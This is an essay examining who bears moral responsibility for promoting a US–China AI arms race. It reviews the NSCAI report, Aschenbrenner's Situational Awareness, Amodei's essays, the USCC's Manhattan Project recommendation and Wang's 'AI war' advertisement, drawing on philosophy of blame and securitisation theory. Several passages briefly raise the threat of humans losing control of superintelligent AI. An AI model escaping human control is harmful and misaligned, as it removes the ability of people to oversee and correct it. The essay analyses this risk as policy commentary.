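# Responsibility for promoting the idea of a US–China AI arms race

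## What does it mean to be responsible for promoting an AI race?

Since 2017, and far more often since 2024, essayists, company leaders, think tanks and official commissions in the United States have described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China that America must win. Race framing presents AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win and the others will lose. Race advocates publicly urge their own side to win this contest, rather than only reporting on it. Critics accuse them of helping to create the rivalry they warned about. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the online AI policy publication Transformer, ends by warning that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Advocates reply that the contest is real and that losing it to an authoritarian state would be worse. To judge between them, readers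 need to know what the race is supposed to be about and what sort of responsibility the critics have in mind.

### The technology and the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, works only within a specific domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Estimates of the time until AGI have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect it within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

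Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. It might follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. Some writers think the first state to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. On this view, countries are in a race that one of them can win, which wasn't true of their competition over electricity.

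In an arms race, each state's weapons buildup gives its rival a reason to build more. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, the war historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock states into these races as much as geopolitical necessity does. AI fits this pattern imperfectly because private firms build most of it, largely for civilian use, and nobody can count it like planes or missiles, so each side has to guess at the other's strength.

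People who fear an AI race worry that the country that starts it may lose it. They also worry that war may become more likely, because militaries hand decisions to machines and leave themselves less time in a crisis, or because one side would rather strike than watch the other pull decisively ahead. A third worry is that humans may lose control of systems smarter than they are. This danger grows if developers who fear coming second skimp on safety work and governments relax the rules to help them. Distrust makes these dangers harder to address. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Washington published its plan for AI dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how distrust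 could get in the way of safety measures.

### The race framing from 2017 to 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to match advanced world levels in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council also called AI "a new focus of international competition", so Chinese officials were using competitive language before most of the American texts were written. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race stem from this plan.

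The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report to Congress in March 2021. The Washington Times (2021) traced the commission's creation to a 2018 defence bill. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". The letter covered military readiness, talent, chips and research funding, but did not discuss AGI.

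AGI became central to the idea of a race in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* the same year. Both wanted democracies to reach powerful AI first. On 19 November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it, went further. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That comes close to what most people call superintelligence, so a reader with the weaker sense of AGI in mind could easily misjudge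 what the commissioners were asking for.

The Trump administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. Its introduction opens with "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summed up the policy as keeping American supremacy in the race with China. By then, some officials had come to define winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, described victory as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. So the American texts do not all promote the same race. If racing to superintelligence proves a disaster, an advocate who wanted more federal research money in 2021 is less responsible than one who called for a race to superintelligence.

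In 2026 the argument turned to slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI models to improve more slowly, but held that simply not building the technology would risk leaving it to authoritarian powers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China went on, but found Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". President Trump said that year, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and again rejected a pause. Lifland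 (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answered on 1 December that the United States should pause first, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless. Even among people who want AI to advance more slowly, much of the argument is still about competition with China.

### Senses of responsibility

When someone calls Aschenbrenner or the USCC "responsible for the AI race", they could mean only that Aschenbrenner or the USCC helped cause it. Causal responsibility of this kind doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody could have expected. The person caused the explosion, but we may doubt that they deserve blame for it. Similarly, the four scholars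 who translated China's 2017 plan put its 2030 target in front of English-speaking readers within days. If their translation contributed to American alarm, they share causal responsibility for that alarm, but it would be absurd to blame them for translating the plan accurately.

Blameworthiness is a stronger charge than liability to criticism. It means being a fitting target of blame for an act or its results, and many philosophers take it to involve liability to some kind of sanction. Liability to criticism is much more common. Anyone who publishes an argument accepts that others may find it weak, which they can do without thinking the author did anything wrong. If a commissioner studied the evidence carefully in 2021 but misread China's intentions, colleagues should point out the mistake, but resentment would be inappropriate.

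Responsibility can also mean a duty to repair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility as an obligation from being held responsible for something. A driver who slides slowly into a parked car on black ice may have done nothing blameworthy but should still leave a note. Similarly, an advocate whose honest claim turns out to be false may owe the public a correction.

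Some philosophers base blame on its future effects. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where a punishment or reward would do most to change behaviour. A fair judgement of named people has to rest on what they did and knew, but Schlick's view could justify blaming people known to be innocent if that were useful. The wish to discourage future alarming essays about China would become a reason to blame the people who wrote earlier ones, whatever they had done.

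### When blame is fitting

People are usually to blame for an act only if it was wrong or careless, they had enough control over it, and they had, or should have had, the relevant knowledge. The first condition is hard to apply to public speech, because a warning about a rival state can be true and valuable. Giving such a warning can still be wrong if, for example, the speaker engages in threat inflation (presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports) or urges a risky course without weighing the risk. The race advocates chose freely to write, but their control over what presidents and companies did afterwards is far more doubtful.

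Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the knowledge condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill under Mary, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameworthy only if he had some idea of what he was doing, why it was wrong, what might follow and what he could have done instead. If he innocently mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse.

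Philosophers disagree about how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some hold that John is to blame for Mary's broken arm only if he believed she might break it. Others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. On the stricter view, race advocates would escape blame for almost anything that follows, since no essayist in 2024 could have predicted a particular crisis in a particular year. On the looser view, the question is whether they could see that talk of a race for dominance might alarm the other side and make caution harder to defend, which does not take unusual foresight. Most philosophers also do not require knowledge in the full sense. Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man did not strictly know that it was poison, because he had no good reason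 to trust the chemist, but he is no less to blame.

Ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault. Suppose that John had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread and ignored a sign above the button. Most people would now blame him. For a writer on Chinese strategy, the equivalent of the booklet is the published record of Chinese policy and the specialists who study it. But Michael Zimmerman and some other philosophers argue that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it goes back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong, such as skipping an inquiry they knew they ought to make. Such moments are hard to find, so much everyday blame would be unjustified on this view. Opponents reply that people could then avoid blame by taking care not to think. The opponents seem to have the stronger argument in the case of public advocacy, because someone who asks a government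 to spend billions against a rival has taken on the job of checking what the rival is doing.

### What the blame is for

Even when every condition holds, an accusation has to specify what the person is to blame for, and accusations against race advocates tend to mix three charges that need very different proof. The first is that advocates are responsible for harm caused by a race, such as a war or an accident with a system that a company rushed out. The second is that they made such harm more likely, whether or not it ever happens. The third is only that they spoke carelessly, whatever followed.

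An invented case separates them. Two towns face each other across a river, and in a bad spring the river floods whichever has the lower wall. Ruth, a columnist in the eastern town, writes that the western town is secretly raising its wall and that the east must build higher at once. Her only evidence is a reader's report of a lorry full of stone. Anyone can read the western town's building plans at its town hall, ten minutes away, but she does not go. Her own council had signed a contract for a higher wall the week before, in a closed meeting she knew nothing about, and nobody in the western town reads her paper. The eastern wall goes up, the western town builds a higher one in response, and in April the river floods a village downstream.

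Ruth is not to blame for the flood, because her column did not contribute to it, and she did not add to the risk of one. But she is to blame for making a serious accusation against her neighbours based only on a lorry, when she could have checked it with a ten-minute walk. She would still be to blame if the stone had been for a wall after all.

The other charges could apply if the facts were different. If the council had still been undecided, and several members had read her column before they voted for the wall, Ruth would have added to the risk, even if the spring then stayed dry. If the village also flooded, she might share the blame for the flood. Under Carolina Sartorio's principle of derivative responsibility, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who is responsible for an act can also be responsible for what it causes, provided that they foresaw the result or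 should have. Her column would still have contributed to the flood only through the councillors' own free choice.

Philosophers disagree about how much the flood itself matters. Andrew Khoury argues that people can be blameworthy only for the moral quality of what they will, never for outcomes, which depend partly on luck. Zimmerman takes a middle position, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, that foreseen consequences add to the things a person is to blame for without making the person more blameworthy. The disagreement matters for race advocates because the worst harms that people fear from an AI race, a war or a lasting loss of control, have not happened. If Zimmerman is right, a catastrophe in 2030 could add to the things that someone who wrote in 2024 is to blame for, but it could not make the writer's earlier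 conduct any worse.

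## What did the best-known calls for an AI race say?

The charges that could fit an advocate depend on what that advocate wrote. The five best-known American calls for a race are probably the NSCAI's final report of 2021, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, the USCC's 2024 report, and an advertisement and open letter that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, addressed to President Trump in January 2025. All five advocated keeping the United States or its allies ahead, but they disagreed about what the lead was for, and some were much surer than others about what China was trying to do.

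### Money for research and the military

In the NSCAI's final report, Schmidt, Work and their fellow commissioners warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends continued. China's published target for 2030 supported their claim about its ambition.

The best-known calls for an AI race consisted mostly of proposals that a government could budget for. These included doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, making the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025, and keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. Supporting these proposals doesn't require believing that anyone will ever build superintelligence.

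The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia or China would comply. But they wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They also proposed regular high-level talks with China about emerging technologies. They saw a long contest in which the rivals would have to keep dealing with each other.

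### A lead that buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than its makers. He released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript, on 4 June 2024. Its central forecast was AGI as soon as 2027, according to Kannegieter (2024), who questioned its assumptions in the online publication Lawfare. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, to then fit decades of military progress into a few years.

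He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead might mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had far better technology, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thought it would probably even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, for instance by finding submarines with better sensors and sabotaging missiles with swarms of tiny drones.

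Aschenbrenner was more careful about China's aims than his chapter title suggests. He wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), and said a Chinese push for AGI would start "if and when" the party recognized the technology's importance. He said American companies had bet far more on AI than Chinese ones and were well ahead. He still recommended planning for an all-out Chinese effort, because he expected rapid progress and soaring revenues to get the party's attention. He also cited the party's record, including its mass detention of Uyghurs and suppression of Hong Kong, as a reason to fear what it might do with superintelligence.

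His argument that China could catch up was more detailed. Chinese firms could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. In ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it might be able to build bigger data centres. He thought Chinese spies could easily steal America's best remaining advantage, its algorithms, from poorly guarded labs. China might even steal a finished AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and use them to develop superintelligence.

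Aschenbrenner put security first. He wanted the United States to protect its AI labs before key discoveries leaked, and to build its computing clusters at home rather than in dictatorships that offered money. He also held that American labs had a duty to work with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the manuscript (2024) includes his forecast that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He clearly thought it should, since he believed no startup could handle superintelligence, but he presented the project as a prediction, whereas the USCC later formally requested one.

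Safety was a large part of his case for a lead. He thought a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because neither side would dare to slow down. A two-month lead would force the United States to rush the development of superintelligence, while a two-year lead would let it spend six months making sure it could control its systems. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke the treaty could gain a decisive advantage within months. He thought nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because it left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He proposed offering China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

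Aschenbrenner did acknowledge the dangers of racing. He warned that the temptation to strike first would be "tremendous", at least initially, and that AGI might arrive during a world war. But he wrote "the United States must win" far more forcefully than he expressed his doubts about Chinese intentions, and a hurried reader would probably remember the slogan. He also expected progress in AI to wake up the Chinese leadership, but he didn't discuss whether a public American campaign to win might do so sooner.

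### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared four months later, in October 2024. Most of it describes the good that powerful AI could do in areas such as medicine, and only a few paragraphs are about geopolitics. In those, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. He suggested that even a temporary advantage might be enough.

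The coalition would then use its lead as both a stick and a carrot. It would maintain "robust military superiority", a phrase quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It would also offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to continued competition.

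Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wanted to offer rivals a settlement from a position of strength. But Aschenbrenner valued the lead largely for the time it would give engineers to make superintelligence safe, whereas in this passage Amodei valued it for protecting and spreading democracy. Amodei feared that autocracies in general might use powerful AI to repress their own people and conquer others, and this fear did not depend on evidence of any particular Chinese programme. He was also more tentative, presenting the strategy as his current guess at the best approach.

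*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing don't usually speak of a "decisive strategic advantage". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term in 2014, used it to mean an advantage big enough for "complete world domination". Military superiority is a weaker goal, since a country can have stronger forces than its rivals without being able to dominate them. Still, the distinction would probably do little to reassure a Chinese official who read that democracies should cut off China's supply of chips, outmatch its army and isolate it until it gave up.

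The physicist Max Tegmark attributed the word "entente" to Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and wrote that the strategy was gaining support among American and allied specialists in national security, AI safety and technology. In January 2026, Amodei returned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which described humanity as entering a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* highlighted his central demand, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This demand matters for judging Amodei's views as a whole, but the 2024 essay did not include it.

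### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most explicit call for a race. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund" a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission said Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and others, and should direct the defence secretary to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating.

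Multiyear authority would let officials promise companies several years of work at once, so they could invest in data centres without waiting for each annual budget. DX is the highest rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which determines which orders suppliers must fill first. If a manufacturer of power equipment had a DX order for an AGI data centre and an ordinary order from a hospital, and could not deliver both on time, it would have to fill the data centre's order first. A rating gives an order priority but does not pay for it, so MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was only half right when it wrote that the DX rating would give AI programmes top funding and resources.

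The commissioners set no budget or timetable for the programme and did not say which agency should run it. One of them, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

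Sources differ on how the commission defined its goal, AGI. The Washington Times (2024) and MeriTalk quoted the commissioners as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the published files now use "surpass". The commission may have corrected an early version. With either word, the definition describes something close to superintelligence.

The commissioners wrote mostly about more ordinary Chinese ambitions. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), they said that Beijing wanted to lead the world in science and technology, keep its economy growing as older industries declined, and stop depending on foreign suppliers for key components. They also described military aims such as autonomous vehicles, faster processing of intelligence, and online influence campaigns. They cited a study that found 119 contracts directly related to AI among almost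 2,000 that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. This supports the claim that China wants powerful AI, but the commissioners offered little evidence that it was racing to AGI.

They stated flatly that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour. They were more guarded about China, which they said would threaten American leadership if it overcame its economic troubles, American export controls and the inefficiencies of its state-led system. They also reported that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. One estimate put Chinese firms about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman had said that Chinese companies were at least two years behind in AI. A country can reasonably want to protect a lead, but these figures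 do not suggest that the United States was about to lose one, which readers might assume on hearing of a new Manhattan Project.

The USCC reported that China had taken part in Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, backed an American-led United Nations resolution on AI in March 2024, and met American officials in Geneva that May to exchange views on AI risks. The commissioners called this engagement "surface-level" because China had shown little willingness to limit military AI and had not supported an American-led declaration on its responsible use. They added that Chinese officials had not publicly answered an American call for a commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle in Lima on 16 November 2024, after the report's information cutoff of 11 October.

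The AGI recommendation includes none of this discussion. It does not require safety testing or set a point at which the programme should slow down. Unlike Aschenbrenner, the commissioners did not propose using part of a lead to work on safety. They may have expected the executive branch to settle such matters along with the contracts. But they did specify a priority rating for suppliers, and a sentence about keeping the system under control would have added little length.

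In March 2026 Luong, a policy analyst at the commission, distinguished AGI as the commissioners had defined it from the "general AI" of Chinese documents, a term for broadly capable systems that often serve practical goals such as higher factory output (*Two Loops*, Luong 2026). The distinction would have been useful in 2024. Luong still described the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI, but the contest she described was largely about whose models the world would adopt. A crash programme to build AGI first might do little to win it.

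### What the commission's advice can do in law

The USCC publishes advice and can't start a Manhattan Project itself. By statute, it monitors and investigates how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and reports to Congress. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings and receive briefings, some of them classified. For the 2024 report, they heard from 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings, one of which dealt with emerging technologies.

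In their letter to the leaders of Congress, the commission's chairman and vice chair described all 32 recommendations as "for congressional consideration". Congress can ignore them without giving a reason. The AGI recommendation's phrase "establish and fund" sounds more like an instruction than "consider legislation", which the commissioners used in several other recommendations, but it has no more legal force.

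Carrying out the full recommendation would require Congress to pass legislation creating and funding the programme, with the president's signature or over a veto. Officials would then have to negotiate the contracts. The defence secretary can already approve DX priority ratings for defence programmes without new legislation, but the commission could not compel the secretary to do so.

The commissioners could make a drastic idea easier for others to take up. Their unanimous vote showed lawmakers that people chosen by both parties supported it, and their text gave congressional staff wording to copy into a bill. They sought this influence, and it was real, but they were only advisers. Anyone who wants to blame them for a government programme must also show that someone with the power to create it took their advice.

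### Wang's "AI war"

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* that the advertisement also directed readers to a five-point plan for the federal government to invest more in AI and change its spending priorities. Wang told Albergotti that he was acting because the new White House planned to support the technology aggressively and was asking the industry for its views.

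"War" is a stronger word than "race" because it implies that China intends harm, as well as being able to compete. Wang sounded certain in his one-sentence advertisement, but he gave no evidence of that intent and did not say what winning would consist of.

The accompanying letter was milder. Wang asked the White House to have agency heads work out where existing regulations covered AI and where they might need new ones. He also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop standards for testing AI systems. He argued that this would keep AI safe without undermining growth or national security. He ended by offering Scale as a partner "so that America wins the AI war". Many people who dislike talk of an AI war would support the modest request for testing standards.

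Wang used calmer language in Congress that spring. *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), his testimony to a House committee on 9 April, opens with what the United States must do to stay ahead of China in an "emerging global race for leadership" in AI. Wang was still advocating a race, but a country can lead without defeating an enemy.

### Different races, different blame

The table sets the five calls side by side.

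| Advocate | China's or autocracies' aims | Main request | Purpose of the lead | Safety and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | World leadership in AI | Research money, an AI-ready military, better chips | Military and economic strength | Human control of nuclear weapons, talks with Beijing |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Intentions unknown, but an all-out AGI effort likely | Secure labs that work with the military | Time for safety, and victory over authoritarian powers | No early treaty, but a deal once America is clearly winning |
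| Amodei, October 2024 | Repression and conquest with powerful AI | A fast-moving democratic coalition that restricts rivals' chips | Military superiority and the spread of democracy | Shared benefits for countries that support the coalition |
| USCC, November 2024 | Technological leadership, self-sufficiency and military strength | A federal crash programme for AGI | American leadership in AGI | No safety terms in the AGI recommendation |
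| Wang, January 2025 | Rivalry for leadership in AI | More federal investment with new priorities | A lead over adversaries | Federal testing standards |

The USCC is the advocate most open to the criticism that it urged a dangerous course without weighing the danger, because its commissioners asked for a race to AGI and attached no safety conditions. That criticism would be wrong about Aschenbrenner, who wrote at length about the danger and gave it as a reason for wanting a lead. Critics can still argue that he weighed the danger badly, or that the race he encouraged would erode the lead he hoped to use for safety.

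If the worry is that American advocates alarmed Beijing, Amodei and Aschenbrenner deserve more blame than the NSCAI. Both men openly hoped for a lead so large that rivals would have to accept terms. The NSCAI commissioners also wanted to stay ahead, but proposed to keep talking to Beijing while doing so. The word "war" is the easiest part of Wang's advertisement to criticise. Someone who objects to the advertisement may not object to the testing standards in the letter, so it helps to specify whether the blame is for the advertisement or the standards.

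## When does describing a race become promoting one?

Many advocates would say that they only reported a race that others had started. China's State Council announced in 2017, without prompting from American essayists, that it wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. On this view, it makes no sense to blame Aschenbrenner for the race.

The USCC can't defend its first recommendation as mere description, since it asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. Wang can't use that defence either, since he told Trump that America must win. Aschenbrenner has a stronger case, because much of his manuscript was a forecast. But a forecast about a rival can help bring about what it predicts, because governments read forecasts about each other and sometimes change course in response.

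### Saying, doing and causing

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it, and what results. Suppose an expert tells a Senate committee, "China will build AGI within three years." She has made a prediction and, because her listeners control the budget, she has probably also warned them. If the senators then vote for new data centres, and officials in Beijing read the transcript and order their own, both decisions are results of what she said.

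The expert can truthfully say that she never asked for data centres, but she can't say that she only described something, because her sentence could be both accurate and a warning. Whether she is to blame for the data centres depends on what she knew and should have foreseen, not on the grammar of her sentence.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is about to fail sends depositors rushing to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and he reserved the term for beliefs that start out false. The term therefore fits the AI race only if China was not already racing when Americans began to say it was, and specialists disagree about whether it was. Merton also noted that the prophet will wrongly cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start. Similarly, if China launched a crash programme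 in 2028, that alone wouldn't show that someone who said in 2024 that it had one was right.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson explain how this might happen with AI. When one country speeds up its investment because it believes it is in a race, the other may take the spending as a sign of aggression and speed up too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and both end up less safe. Each round of spending then seems to confirm that the race is real. Their account is plausible, but it doesn't show that China has reacted to American talk in this way.

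### Making AI a matter of survival

Securitisation theory deals with how an alarming text can lead to a government response. Its best-known statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They compared calling something a security threat to other acts performed with words, "like betting, giving a promise, naming a ship" (quoted in E-International Relations). Someone declares that a thing people value, such as the nation, will not survive without urgent action. The issue becomes securitised only if the relevant audience accepts this claim, and governments can then justify measures that would normally be unacceptable.

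The speaker does not need to hold office. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, the political scientist Rita Floyd discusses people who cannot take emergency measures themselves but request them from those who can. The USCC commissioners fit this description exactly, and Aschenbrenner fits it fairly well. Under the theory, critics can therefore call an essay an attempt to securitise AI without claiming that the attempt worked.

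In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd also distinguishes between an audience that accepts talk of a threat and a government that also changes its behaviour. Washington's actions have not always matched its speeches. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

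Many scholars who use the theory treat securitisation as something to resist, but Floyd thinks it is sometimes permissible, as it might be against a very deadly infectious disease. She adapted five conditions from the ethics of war, which Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, sets out as follows:

- There is a real danger that is likely enough to threaten the survival or essential character of something.
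- The thing under threat deserves protection because it serves basic human needs. A state must also respect the needs of outsiders.
- Those who sound the alarm sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good exceeds the expected harm.
- Emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

An advocate who sincerely fears China would satisfy Floyd's condition about intentions, but the threat must also be real. The condition about alternatives is demanding too, because it requires comparing a crash programme with options such as a negotiated slowdown. Meeting all five conditions only makes emergency measures permissible. In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd adds that such measures can be obligatory only as a last resort. Someone who writes that America "must" win is claiming an obligation, and so has more to prove than someone who writes that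 America may compete.

Floyd's conditions are so strict that she accepts there may be no real case that meets them. The criminologist Ian Loader, replying in the same symposium, saw a practical difficulty in that people who are securitising an issue often deny doing so. For example, an advocate may insist that they only described a race. Floyd's conditions can help us judge the measures the advocate asked for, but we first need to decide whether the advocate asked for any.

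### The case against *Situational Awareness*

The most direct attack on the reporting defence appeared weeks after Aschenbrenner's manuscript. In the LessWrong essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), an author posting as GideonF called Aschenbrenner's account of national security "performative" rather than descriptive, and thought it would make the dangerous world it described more likely.

GideonF's evidence came partly from word counts. Aschenbrenner mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three referred to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly referred to the danger that AGI poses to humanity. These counts are good evidence of what he emphasised but weaker evidence that he neglected safety, since he could discuss the control of superintelligence for pages without using "humanity" or "existential".

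The contrast between performative and descriptive is also too sharp. Austin began with a similar division between utterances that describe and utterances that do something, but gave it up because stating a fact is also doing something. Aschenbrenner's claim that China was adding electricity capacity quickly is a description anyone can check, but it was also part of his case for an American effort. GideonF's better point is that a forecaster who recommends policies that would make the forecast come true is a participant in what happens.

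GideonF relied on the historical work of Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who asked why great powers so often fail to act together against dangers to all humanity. Sears died in 2023, shortly after finishing his dissertation. Its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72), and AI since 2014. Sears found that people who wanted to protect humanity competed with people who wanted to protect the nation. When the national view prevailed, the great powers feared each other more than they feared the common danger.

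The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. GideonF counted biological weapons as at least a partial success for international cooperation, along with the ozone hole. So countries don't always treat such problems as national rivalries, and GideonF argued that expert communities can help decide whether they do.

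GideonF also used history to question Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of an American lead on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. If officials come to see AI as a matter of national survival, they may not notice that they are far enough ahead to slow down. This is a serious objection because the plan works only if they notice.

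Sears's cases can't show how much difference one essay makes, though. He thought the outcome depended on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of domestic groups, and leaders' beliefs. Aschenbrenner could hope to influence leaders' beliefs but could do very little about the balance of power.

Several readers objected in the comments. One said that Aschenbrenner had made empirical claims, and that critics who thought them false should explain why. Another thought he had failed to consider treating AGI as a threat to humanity, but was still more likely to be right about the best course. A third called the argument circular, because Sears's definition of failure already includes failing to deal with the danger. GideonF conceded that the wording was poor and the definition "quite slippery", but maintained that Aschenbrenner's approach was among the worst available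 and seemed more dangerous than ordinary governance of AI. The third reader then asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a joint effort to protect humanity was likely. GideonF may be right about Aschenbrenner's approach, but that depends on how dangerous the race would be, and calling his text performative does not show how dangerous it would be.

One commenter, who agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis, felt that he had written it to bring a story into existence. The evidence was Aschenbrenner's tone and a burst of supportive posts on launch day, which isn't enough to establish a motive.

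### Waking China

The political commentator Richard Hanania was also worried about self-fulfilling prophecies. According to Hanania, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether his work might itself make China focus on AI. Aschenbrenner acknowledged a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. This answer matters for blame because he cannot claim that the danger never occurred to him, although he can say he judged the benefits greater.

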